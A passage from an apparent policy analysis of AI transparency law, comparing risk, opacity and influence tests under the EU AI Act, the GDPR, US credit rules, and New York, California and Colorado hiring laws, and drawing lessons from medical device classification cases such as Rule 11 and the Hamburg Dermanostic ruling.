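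The methods also give developers different incentives. Suppose the hospital replaces its neural network with a points score that nurses can follow, and the system's opacity falls from 5 to 1. If the regulator takes the higher of the risk and opacity scores, the system stays in the heavy tier. If the regulator adds them, it moves to the middle tier. If the regulator multiplies them, it drops to the light tier, even though a bad ranking would endanger patients just as much. Multiplication therefore gives developers the strongest incentive both to simplify their systems and to cheat on the opacity test.

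Multiplying the scores also makes a system's tier depend on how the regulator numbers the scales. The scores only show order, so the regulator could as easily number them from 0 to 4 as from 1 to 5. A system in the middle of both scales would score 3 × 3 = 9 out of 25, or 36%, on the 1-to-5 numbering and go in the middle tier. On the 0-to-4 numbering, the same system would score 2 × 2 = 4 out of 16, or 25%, and go in the light tier.

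A regulator could separate the recommender from the formula by giving risk more weight. If risk counts for 90% of the score and opacity for 10%, which is roughly the share Canada gives its whole algorithm area, the recommender scores 1.4 out of 5 and falls in the light tier, while the formula scores 4.6 and falls in the heavy tier. But at that weight, opacity makes almost no difference except near a boundary between tiers, as in the Canadian assessments.

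The American bank guidance suggests a better arrangement, in which regulators look at materiality first and consider opacity only for high-stakes systems. The recommender would stay in the light tier. The welfare formula and the triage tool would both need documents on data, testing and oversight. The triage tool's developer would also have to show that the tool's explanations match its model, but the welfare agency could skip this step because people can understand its formula directly. Each extra duty would address the problem that triggered it, and regulators would not have to measure the opacity of low-stakes systems.

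Like any risk tier, this arrangement fails if a company misclassifies an opaque system as low-risk. SR 26-2 addresses this by having banks monitor immaterial models for signs that they have become material. A transparency law could require a basic register of low-risk systems for the same purpose, which would cost much less than a technical file.

### Reasons for every refusal

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. A statement that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

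For a points formula, the work is easy. One method in the commentary is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark. The lender then reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. In this invented example, the pass mark is 210:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
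| Payment record | 35 | 70 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Existing debts | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| Income | 60 | 55 | None |
| Total | 155 | 215 | |

A lender that scores applicants by adding points for each factor could quickly report its reasons, such as a poor payment record and a short credit history. A neural network does not assign separate points to each factor, so a lender using one needs a post-hoc explanation and evidence that the explanation matches the model. Both lenders have the same duty, but meeting it properly costs the second one more. This kind of rule therefore encourages interpretable models without a test that companies could manipulate to qualify for lighter duties.

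The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, applied it to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it concluded that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. It also said that post-hoc explanations are approximations and that a lender must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models. In 2023 it warned lenders not to simply tick the closest reason on the sample form. For example, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop must give more detail than "purchasing history".

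The duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, which bind lenders whatever guidance the CFPB keeps in force. The circulars only interpret the law. They matter more for enforcement, because lenders can learn from them how strictly the regulator intends to read the word "specific".

### The European right to an explanation

In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the EU's Court of Justice explained what the GDPR's right to information about automated decisions requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing EUR 10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated them a poor risk. Customers can have this right against a credit agency as well as the company that refuses them, because the court held in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling that producing a score can itself be an automated decision.

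The court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither the formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow either. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. An agency could do this for a neural network by changing the inputs and running the network again. But the loan example in the previous section shows that such an explanation can be true and still mislead someone whose other circumstances change.

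The ruling also prevents a company from refusing an explanation simply by claiming a trade secret. The company has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The ruling therefore addresses two of Burrell's three sources of opacity, secrecy and lack of expertise, better than the third, complexity.

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a system's risk tier determines whether it is covered, and the same duty applies to all covered systems. The article covers only decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, excluding those for critical infrastructure such as power and water supply. A person can ask for an explanation of such a decision however simple or complex the system is. This right also covers decisions in which a human took part, which fall outside the GDPR's rules on fully automated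 decisions. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

The duty in Article 86 falls on the deployer, who may know little about the model. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system has to rely on the provider's instructions when it explains the main elements of a refusal. If the instructions are vague, a large bank can probably press the provider for more detail or buy from another provider, but a small employer that subscribes to recruitment software has much less bargaining power.

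France has the strictest version. In June 2018, the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, conditionally approved a law that let public agencies make individual decisions using only an algorithm (decision 2018-765 DC). The agency must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them. An agency may not rely solely on an algorithm if the algorithm can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation, or if the agency cannot disclose how it works without revealing a protected secret.

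The French ruling turns a duty to explain into a ban on making decisions solely with software that changes its own rules while in use. An agency usually knows whether its software does this, so the ruling doesn't need a general measure of opacity. The ban doesn't cover a neural network that engineers train once and then leave unchanged, though the agency would still have to explain the network's decisions in detail. An agency can also keep a self-learning system if an official makes the final decision, but it may be unclear how much that official really decides.

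### Where a fixed duty falls short

A duty to give reasons makes opaque models harder to use only if somebody checks the reasons. An applicant who reads that her credit history is too short can check its length, but not whether it was the main reason she was refused. The simulation by Caraker and colleagues showed that an equally good model might have given her a different reason. A lender could pick a cheap explanation method, send out plausible reasons and never learn how many were wrong. To prevent this, a supervisor would have to test a sample of the reasons against the model, as an inspector could do with explanation cards.

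Reasons for individual decisions also don't reveal patterns across them. Suppose a lender refuses loans to 1,000 recent immigrants and truthfully tells each that their credit history is too short. None of them can see how many others got the same answer, or whether short histories predict default in this group. Finding out requires test results for whole groups, which belong in a technical file.

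People who never learn of a decision cannot benefit. A rejected borrower knows about the refusal, but someone who never saw a job advertisement does not know that an algorithm showed it to others. The Canadian benefits claimants are in a similar position if nobody tells them that a model closed their case.

Even with a fixed duty, legislators still have to consider risk when they choose which decisions it covers. The GDPR limits its rules to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and American law singles out credit decisions. Without such a limit, the music service would have to give listeners a reason for every song. The limit can be fairly low, as the EUR 10 phone contract shows, because a single explanation takes far less work to produce than a technical file.

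A duty to give reasons works well for the welfare formula, because the agency can send a refused claimant the points for each item and the total required, and the claimant can then correct a mistake. The duty works badly for the triage tool. A patient who has waited too long may be entitled to an explanation afterwards, but they needed someone to test the tool before the hospital used it.

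## Why a provider gains by understating a system's influence

Many transparency laws contain an influence test, based on how much a system's output affects a decision. The company that would bear the duties usually applies this test itself, so it can qualify for lighter duties by understating its system's influence or risk. For example, a recruitment firm might call its ranking of applicants a "sorting aid" even though the recruiters who use it never look past the first ten names.

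### When understatement pays

Take a company that cares only about cost. Compliance costs it C. If it understates, it saves C but runs a probability p that a regulator finds out and imposes a sanction F. Understatement pays when

C > p × F

Suppose C is EUR 30,000 a year and F is EUR 300,000. The figures are illustrative, though C is close to the yearly estimate for an average product in the Commission's cost study. The company then gains by understating whenever p is below 10%. At 5%, the expected sanction is EUR 15,000, so understating saves the company EUR 15,000 on average. At 20%, the expected sanction is EUR 60,000, so complying is cheaper.

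Here p is the probability that a regulator examines a company and then proves that it understated its system's influence. If the regulator examines one company in five each year and can prove its case against a quarter of the examined companies that understate, p is 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%. Understatement is hard to prove under an influence test because an output's influence depends on what busy people do with it every day, which an inspector can't learn from the model's code.

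Opacity can strengthen the temptation to understate a system's influence, because an opaque system costs more to document properly and outsiders find it harder to notice that it is deciding cases. Suppose compliance costs EUR 20,000 for a points formula and EUR 40,000 for a neural network, and the regulator would catch understatement 15% of the time for the formula and 5% for the network. Deterring understatement would then take a sanction of about EUR 133,000 for the formula's provider and EUR 800,000 for the network's.

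Regulators are not the only people a company has to worry about. A fuller version of the condition is

C > p × (F + R) + D + L

where R is the damage to the company's reputation if the regulator exposes it, D is the profit it loses because customers want the missing documents, and L is the expected rise in what it pays in lawsuits. With R at EUR 100,000, D at EUR 5,000 and L at EUR 3,000, understatement pays only if p is below 5.5%.

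D can also be negative. An employer that buys a recruitment tool often has duties, such as notifying applicants, that disappear if the tool falls outside the law. The employer may therefore prefer a vendor who understates the tool's influence. If this preference is worth EUR 10,000 a year to the vendor, D is −10,000 and the threshold rises to about 9%. Large banks and hospitals are more likely to insist on documents because their supervisors ask for them.

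Many companies obey the law without making this calculation, and others misjudge their systems' influence in good faith. The model does not predict how many companies will understate that influence, but it helps drafters compare rules by how each one affects C, p and F.

### Real and cosmetic changes

A company can get a lighter tier of duties without lying if it changes its system or procedures so that the lighter tier is correct. A real change makes the decision depend less on the system or simplifies the model, while a cosmetic one leaves the decision as it was and adds something that looks like an improvement, such as an employee who approves every output or a post-hoc explanation nobody has checked.

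Cosmetic changes are cheap. Suppose an employer receives 5,000 applications a year and pays its recruiters EUR 30 an hour. A real review that takes ten minutes per application costs EUR 25,000 a year. Glancing at the tool's output for ten seconds and clicking "approve" costs about EUR 400. If full compliance costs EUR 30,000, both are cheaper than complying. With a sanction of EUR 300,000, the ten-second review is cheaper than the real one only if p, the probability of being sanctioned, is below about 8%.

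In this example, the same rule can produce either result. If the real review took 15 minutes per application, it would cost EUR 37,500, and an employer that feared inspection would comply.

A developer who replaces a neural network with a points formula pays mostly once, for the development work, although the formula may be less accurate. The simpler model costs no more to run, and an inspector can confirm the change by reading the code. Human review, however, costs money every day, so a company can introduce it honestly and then let it become a formality as the workload grows.

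### How far people follow advice

Whether a human reviewer reduces a system's influence depends on how the reviewer behaves. Psychologists measure this by asking people for an estimate, showing them some advice and letting them revise:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a stranger weighs 70 kg, sees a suggestion of 80 kg and settles on 75 kg, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

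*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports an experiment in which about 200 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. They all received the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from other people. The average weight of advice, which measures how far participants moved from their first guess towards the advice, was 0.45 for the supposed algorithm and 0.30 for the supposed people. The supposed algorithm therefore had a large influence, though participants were far from following it blindly.

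Guessing strangers' weights is very different from professional work. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggested category was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
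|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

All of these people could interpret the output, see the original image and disagree freely. That should have made them ideal reviewers, yet even the most experienced got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The experiment had no group without suggestions, and the misleading cases may have been harder, so the table does not show exactly how much of the gap the advice caused, but the gap is too large to ignore.

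Reviewers do better when they have information that the system doesn't use. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen calls about possible child abuse see a computed risk score. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some calls. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. The staff had spoken to callers and could look up a family's records.

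An employer that actually relies less on a good hiring tool may choose worse applicants. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied a test for job applicants at 15 firms. Workers stayed about 15% longer in their jobs after the firms introduced the test, and managers who more often overruled its recommendations hired people who left sooner. A drafter who rewards human review should want it for reasons other than better hiring overall, such as catching errors in one person's record or having somebody who is answerable for the result.

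A law cannot establish how much a system influences decisions just by requiring a human reviewer, even a trained one with the power to overrule the system. The regulator needs evidence of how often the reviewer's judgement changes the outcome, and laws differ considerably in whether they require it.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to choose people for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

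The duties apply only if the tool's output serves to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed this phrase in its rules. A score or ranking counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including human judgement.

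Under the weighting rule, an employer that gives the score 51% of the total and an interview 49% is covered. If it swaps the two percentages, it has a good argument that it is not covered, although most of the same people will get the job. An employer that keeps no formal weights can assert that the interview mattered more. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) says employers have "unfettered discretion" to determine whether the law covers them, and cites a count of only 19 published audits in the first six months.

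*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports a search of 391 employers' websites by 155 student investigators. They found audit reports for 18 employers (fewer than 5%) and notices to candidates for 13 (just over 3%).

These figures don't establish whether the other 95% broke the law. Some employers may use no automated tool, or may use one in a way that falls outside the city's definition. The rules also let employers send notices by email or post, which someone searching their websites would not see. The compliance rate is the number of audits divided by the number of employers that owed one, and nobody outside the companies knows the second number. The rate would be 90% if 20 of the 391 employers owed an audit, but 9% if 200 did. Wright and colleagues coined the phrase "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing web posting could equally mean that an employer followed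 the law or evaded it.

Another of their findings hints at selective disclosure. Nearly all of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb minimum for acceptable hiring. A ratio of 0.8 means that a group was selected at four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group. Employers with worse results may have decided that their tools were out of scope, or stopped using them, but good tools would produce the same pattern.

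The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the department handled complaints. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, while the department had found one. The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits, which made it fairly safe for employers to stay silent.

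One case found against 17 potential violations suggests that p, the detection rate, is roughly 6%, even among companies the department had looked at. The true rate could be higher, because some of the 17 may not be actual violations. At 6%, a sanction has to be about 17 times the cost of compliance to deter a company that cares only about money.

Whether New York's sanction is that large depends on how the city counts violations. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) gives the starting penalty as $500. Later violations cost $500 to $1,500 each, and every day of use is a separate violation. Suppose an audit costs $10,000, so that the sanction must exceed roughly $167,000. A single $500 penalty is far too small, but a full year of daily penalties would total between about $182,000 and $546,500, which is enough. The law as written can therefore deter, but only if the department finds the tool and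 charges for each day.

### California's test: no human involvement

California's rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses subject to the state's consumer privacy law. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions about finance, housing, education, work or healthcare. A covered business must give notice before using the technology and explain on request how it reached a result. With some exceptions, it must also let people opt out or appeal to a human.

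An earlier draft of the rules covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency narrowed this to use "without any human involvement" in order to focus on a higher-risk use and simplify the rules for businesses. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

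This test is better than only requiring a human in the process. An employee who clicks "approve" on every screen does not analyse anything, so the ten-second review in the earlier example should fail. But the radiologists in the mammography experiment would probably have met all three conditions while following most of the wrong suggestions, because the test covers the reviewer's skills and procedure but not whether the review ever changes a result.

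The reward for passing is also very large, because the business escapes all the duties for that technology at once. According to the National Law Review, sufficient human involvement keeps a technology outside the definition and so avoids the "burdensome compliance activities". This advice is correct and legal. Some companies will respond by hiring competent reviewers and giving them time, while others will write a procedure that mentions analysis and leave the workload unchanged. An applicant will have trouble telling the two apart, since neither company has to notify them.

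### What Colorado enacted in 2026

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) lists what legislators dropped, including mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care. Most of the remaining duties concern transparency. Developers must give deployers documents on the system's uses, training data and limits. Deployers must notify people beforehand and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, describe in plain language the role the system played.

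These duties apply if the system "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or a home. Its output must be more than a de minimis (roughly, trivial) factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Having a human reviewer does not automatically exempt the system. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, complained that this threshold is significantly lower than California's.

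The influence test, like a risk tier, does not depend on how the system works. The US Chamber of Commerce wants the state to exempt tools that apply fixed criteria set by people because, it argues, they exercise no discretion. That exemption would add a form of opacity test to a law based on influence.

Much then depends on what "de minimis" means and who has to prove that a system's influence was or wasn't de minimis. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), issued in August, offered two definitions. Standard 1 would exempt only factors with a trifling, trivial or incidental impact. Standard 2 would exempt any factor that is not substantial, and would allow a company to argue that other information played a significantly larger role. Both standards presume influence if the decision-maker reviewed an output about the person and the decision was consistent with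 it.

In practice, the two standards differ mainly in what evidence rebuts the presumption. Under Standard 1, a deployer could show that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output. Under Standard 2, it could show that a knowledgeable person with authority independently reviewed substantial other information, and that the outcome agreed with that information. According to the law firm blog Byte Back (2026), Standard 2 would make it easier to assert that a technology falls outside the act.

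The department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft of 6 October and kept the presumption. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the choice in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* but criticized the presumption for confusing correlation with causation. The presumption applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool, which Crenshaw argues removes the incentive for human review.

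A tool and a careful reviewer can often agree without either influencing the other. If each judges 90% of cases correctly and their errors are unrelated, they will agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. But a presumption of influence only decides who must bring the evidence. The deployer has the records and the reviewer on its staff, while a rejected applicant has neither. The incentive also remains if a genuine review is enough to rebut the presumption.

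The most useful idea in the notice was Standard 1's example of a reviewer recording a judgement before seeing the tool's answer. An inspector could then approximate the weight of advice by counting how often the reviewer switched to that answer. Crenshaw reports that the interim draft accepts "other contemporaneous evidence", which could include such records, but a deployer can also rely on a description of its review process. A description is easier to produce and is weak evidence of the tool's actual influence. EPIC, a privacy group that commented with two other consumer organisations, criticised provisions that deployers could use to evade responsibility.

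Developers can also avoid the duty to provide documents, because they owe them only where somebody marketed, configured, contracted or licensed the system to materially influence a consequential decision. The act also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. A vendor could remove the numerical score from its recruitment tool and sell it as a summariser. If the summaries describe one applicant as "an exceptional leader" and another as "adequate", recruiters may follow them just as closely as they followed the score. The draft rules treat opinions and characterisations as inferences, which can count as influence, but they repeat the exclusion for summarising tools, so the vendor could argue that its tool is exempt. The tool would be harder to market, however, because a promise to pick the best candidates is more attractive to buyers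 than a promise to organise information.

Colorado's enforcement provisions keep both the probability of detection (p) and the penalty (F) low at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the transparency duties, and the legislature gave the department $46,190 for the year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee. Until 2030, a company notified of a violation generally has 60 days to correct it if correction is possible. A company that understates its system's influence and complies only when caught therefore has an expected cost of p × C, where C is the cost of compliance, so waiting is cheaper than complying unless detection is certain. The act removes the grace period for knowing or repeated violations, but the attorney general has to show that the company knew, and a vague influence test makes it easy to claim ignorance.

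### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A bank refused OQ a loan after receiving a low score, and OQ asked SCHUFA for information about the score. The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision, and the bank could say that its staff had decided.

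The court ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the court relied on the finding that an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The presence of bank employees did not change this. The court also worried that a narrower reading would leave a gap, since the bank usually cannot explain the score and the agency would not have to.

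This stops companies from relying on one arrangement, in which a supplier does the calculation and a customer only formally makes the decision. It also makes classification matter more, because, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes, the court read the GDPR as prohibiting automated decisions in principle, not only when someone objects. The GDPR's exceptions include decisions that a contract requires or that the person has explicitly consented to.

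The ruling's test is what happens to people with low scores, which is closer to actual influence than a reviewer's job description. But it has the same statistical weakness as Colorado's presumption, because a bank that examined every file carefully would also refuse most people with low scores if the scores were accurate. The judges did not have to deal with this, since they took the facts from the German court that referred the case. They also set no threshold for "strongly". A supplier's duties can depend on how its customers use its scores, which it may not know.

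### One recruiter under four tests

Suppose a tool ranks 200 applicants. A recruiter who understands the ranking reads it alongside the CVs and can change it, but nearly always invites the top ten.

| Law | What brings the tool within the law | Likely result here |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | The ranking is the only criterion, outweighs every other or overrules them | Outside, if the employer says the CVs count at least as much |
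| California | Nobody with the skill and authority analyses the output | Outside, if the recruiter really analyses it |
| Colorado | The ranking is more than a de minimis factor and affects the outcome | Presumed inside, but the employer can rebut |
| GDPR after SCHUFA | The employer draws strongly on the ranking | Probably inside, because invitations nearly always follow it |

The employer gains most from a cosmetic change in New York and California, where its own description of the process can remove every duty. Colorado and the EU make this harder by considering whether outcomes match the system's output. None of the four requires the employer to settle whether the ranking influences the recruiter by having the recruiter assess a sample of applicants without it and comparing the choices.

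Basing a tier purely on a system's use avoids the problem. If the law covers every tool that ranks job applicants, an employer gains nothing by adding a reviewer who approves everything, though the rule also gives it no reason to add a careful one. The AI Act would work this way for listed uses, but it exempts systems that do not materially influence decisions.

Opacity tiers can lead to more real changes if the test is applied to the model itself, because a developer who wants the tier with lighter duties then has to build a simpler model. If attaching an explanation is enough to qualify, most developers will do that, because it costs far less than a new model. Credit law's duty to give accurate reasons is also hard to avoid with cosmetic changes, since it still applies when a lender hires a reviewer.

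## Evidence from medical device classification

Medical device classification provides the best available evidence on whether companies understate what their products do to get lighter duties. The United States has sorted devices into risk classes since 1976, and the EU since the 1990s. As under the EU AI Act, a device's class depends mainly on the purpose its manufacturer states. A higher class can add hundreds of thousands of euros to a product's cost, so manufacturers have a strong reason to aim for a low one.

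### Who decides the class

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation, adopted in 2017 and in force for manufacturers since May 2021, sorts devices into four classes. Manufacturers classify their own products by applying the regulation's rules to each product's intended purpose. They can declare on their own that a class I product complies, but for the higher classes they have to involve a notified body, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) summarises. The estimates of device numbers below come from the European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025), which scaled up figures from an Italian national database.

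| EU class | Risk | Who checks before sale | Estimated devices on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | The manufacturer, except for features such as sterility | 540,000 |
| IIa | Low to medium | A notified body | 620,000 |
| IIb | Medium to high | A notified body | 620,000 |
| III | High | A notified body, in the most detail | 220,000 |

About 240,000 of the class I devices, or 12% of the whole market, need no notified body. A much larger share of manufacturers has no notified body, since only about 15,400 of roughly 38,000 are clients of one.

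This arrangement is weak because a notified body can object to a class that is too low only if the manufacturer submits the product to it, and a manufacturer that has wrongly chosen class I has no reason to do so. National authorities can correct the mistake, but only if they find the product.

In the United States, the FDA has sorted types of device into three classes, and a manufacturer finds its product's class by looking for the matching type. Most class I devices, such as elastic bandages, go on sale without FDA review. For most class II devices, the manufacturer must show the FDA that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, need full approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

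A new product that matches no existing type starts in class III, and its manufacturer has to persuade the FDA to move it to a lower class. An American company therefore has little to gain from choosing a convenient class, but it can benefit greatly from arguing that its product is not a regulated device, either under the Cures Act test for clinical software or because the product is only for "general wellness".

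### What a higher class costs

The Commission estimates that clinical evidence for a new device costs EUR 1.5 million if the device is in class III or implantable, and EUR 500,000 for other devices in classes IIa and IIb. Annual audits cost a small manufacturer about EUR 13,750 a year, or EUR 68,750 over five years. When a notified body has to review a change to the technical documentation, its fee averages EUR 52,500. For software that changes often, these reviews can cost more than the audits, since three in five years would come to EUR 157,500.

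These averages cover all kinds of device, and an app may need much less clinical evidence than a heart valve. A class I manufacturer doesn't pay a notified body for audits or changes, but it still has to write a technical file and evaluate its product clinically, so it saves only part of the amount.

American fees differ just as sharply. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA's standard fee was $24,335 to review a claim of equivalence and $540,783 to review an application for full approval. Exempt class I products had no review fee.

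A device's risk class also affects what the public can read. Manufacturers of class III and implantable devices in the EU must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance, which costs EUR 42,000 to 70,000 to draft and translate. Most diagnostic software is in a lower class and isn't implantable, so only notified bodies and authorities see the detailed evidence for it.

### When class I was the correct answer

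Before 2021, manufacturers rarely had to understate the risk of medical software to have it placed in class I, the lowest risk class. The Medical Device Directive had no rule written for software, so most stand-alone programs fell under a residual rule that put all remaining powered devices in class I. Bristows' *A forensic dissection of revised classification Rule 11* notes that this happened even when the software could significantly affect a patient's health. Sidley's *Software as Medical Device* (2019) gives the same account of the directive.

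Apps that assess skin cancer show how poorly a product's class could match its function. In a 2020 *BMJ* review, Freeman and colleagues examined nine studies of six such apps. Two of the apps, SkinVision and SkinScan, were class I devices with the CE mark that allows sale in the EU. SkinVision caught 80% of malignant or premalignant lesions in the studies that checked it against a reliable diagnosis. SkinScan missed all five melanomas in its only study, which covered just 15 lesions. The reviewers concluded that the process for awarding the mark did not protect the public adequately.

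An app that may tell someone with melanoma not to worry does not belong in the lowest risk class. But the directive allowed its manufacturer to put it there, so the classification is evidence of a bad rule rather than dishonesty by the manufacturer.

### Rule 11

Legislators responded with Rule 11 of the 2017 regulation. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they may cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if a change in a vital sign could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

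The main interpretation is the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), known as MDCG 2019-11. The group consists of representatives of the member states, and its guidance is not binding. It classifies software by two factors from an international framework, namely how serious the patient's condition is and how significant the software's information is for the decision:

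| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives the decision | Software only informs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The columns are a form of influence test. A company that makes a tool for critically ill patients can move it from class III to IIa by persuading others that it only informs the doctor, but cannot reach class I that way. The international framework puts three of the nine combinations in its lowest category, while the European guidance puts those three in IIa.

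Opacity does not affect a device's class in the table. A hospital triage tool would be in the same class whether it ran on a neural network or on a points score that nurses could add up.

Bristows reports that Rule 11 moved the vast majority of medical software up to class IIa or higher, leaving almost none in class I. The Commission's device estimates do not count software separately, so they cannot confirm the size of the move. Companies that answered the Commission's consultation in 2025 complained that most software was now in class IIa.

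Bristows also criticises the rule for classifying software by how bad an outcome could be, with little weight given to how likely it is. If a decision based on the software "may cause" death, the software is in class III even when the chance is remote.

### The Hamburg ruling

The best-documented dispute over the new rule concerns Dermanostic, a German company whose app lets patients send a dermatologist photographs of a skin problem and a completed questionnaire about their medical history. The dermatologist looks at the pictures, asks for more if necessary, and sends back a diagnosis. The app does not analyse the photographs.

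Dermanostic had declared its app a class I device, and a competitor, OnlineDoctor, asked the courts for an interim ban on selling it in that class. According to Taylor Wessing's *Zur Risikoklassifizierung von Gesundheitsapps* (2024), the Regional Court of Hamburg held on 10 January 2024 that the app did not have to be in class IIa or above. On 20 June 2024 the Higher Regional Court reversed this decision and barred Dermanostic from offering the app for its stated purpose without certification in class IIa, IIb or III.

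The case depended on the meaning of "provide". A&O Shearman's *Telemedicine software under scrutiny* explains that the appeal court took the word to include merely passing information on, so the app could "provide" information without generating or filtering it. The court reasoned that the regulation aims for a high level of health protection, and that the abstract risk to patients from telemedicine software was too high for class I.

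There are good arguments against the ruling. On the court's reading, any program that forwards medical information could fall into class IIa. A&O Shearman adds that a court should look at the concrete risk. Forwarding a photograph does not in itself make a wrong diagnosis more likely, particularly when the dermatologist can ask for a better photograph. Certifying the app would not prevent a doctor's misjudgement either. *OLG Hamburg Entscheidung über asynchrone Telemedizin birgt Herausforderungen* (2024), a statement from the Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung, a trade body for digital health companies, called the decision an obstacle to digital medicine.

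Some critics doubt that the app is a medical device at all. *No, Telemedicine Software Is Not Class IIa Under The MDR*, by OpenRegulatory, a consultancy that advises software manufacturers, points out that the guidance MDCG 2019-11 gives telemedicine systems as an example of communication systems, which it does not count as devices. According to OpenRegulatory, neither the court nor Dermanostic mentioned the guidance. If so, the court settled an important question of interpretation without considering the main document on it, although the court was free to disagree with it.

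Dermanostic openly stated that its app's purpose included the "examination of skin changes", and OnlineDoctor relied on that description when it challenged the app's classification. The two courts disagreed about the law.

DocCheck's *Derma-Rechtsstreit* reports that OnlineDoctor itself relied on transitional rules for older products while it sought class IIa certification, which it expected in about 2025. DocCheck suspects that OnlineDoctor was using device law to attack a rival. Whatever the motive, the case shows that competitors can enforce a classification. They know the market well, and they lose customers when a rival avoids a cost they have to pay. A sales ban can also hurt a company much more than a fine. But competitors may attack a defensible classification as readily as a false one, because they have no reason to limit themselves to cases where the law is clear.

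The dispute continued after the ruling. Medtech Insight's *Modified Dermatology App Now Escapes Ban As German Court Cases Continue* reports that a modified version of a dermatology app was no longer banned. Citeline's *Dermanostic* mentions speculation that the company's difficulties were due to the confusing software rule or the date the app obtained its class I status.

### The guidance after 2025

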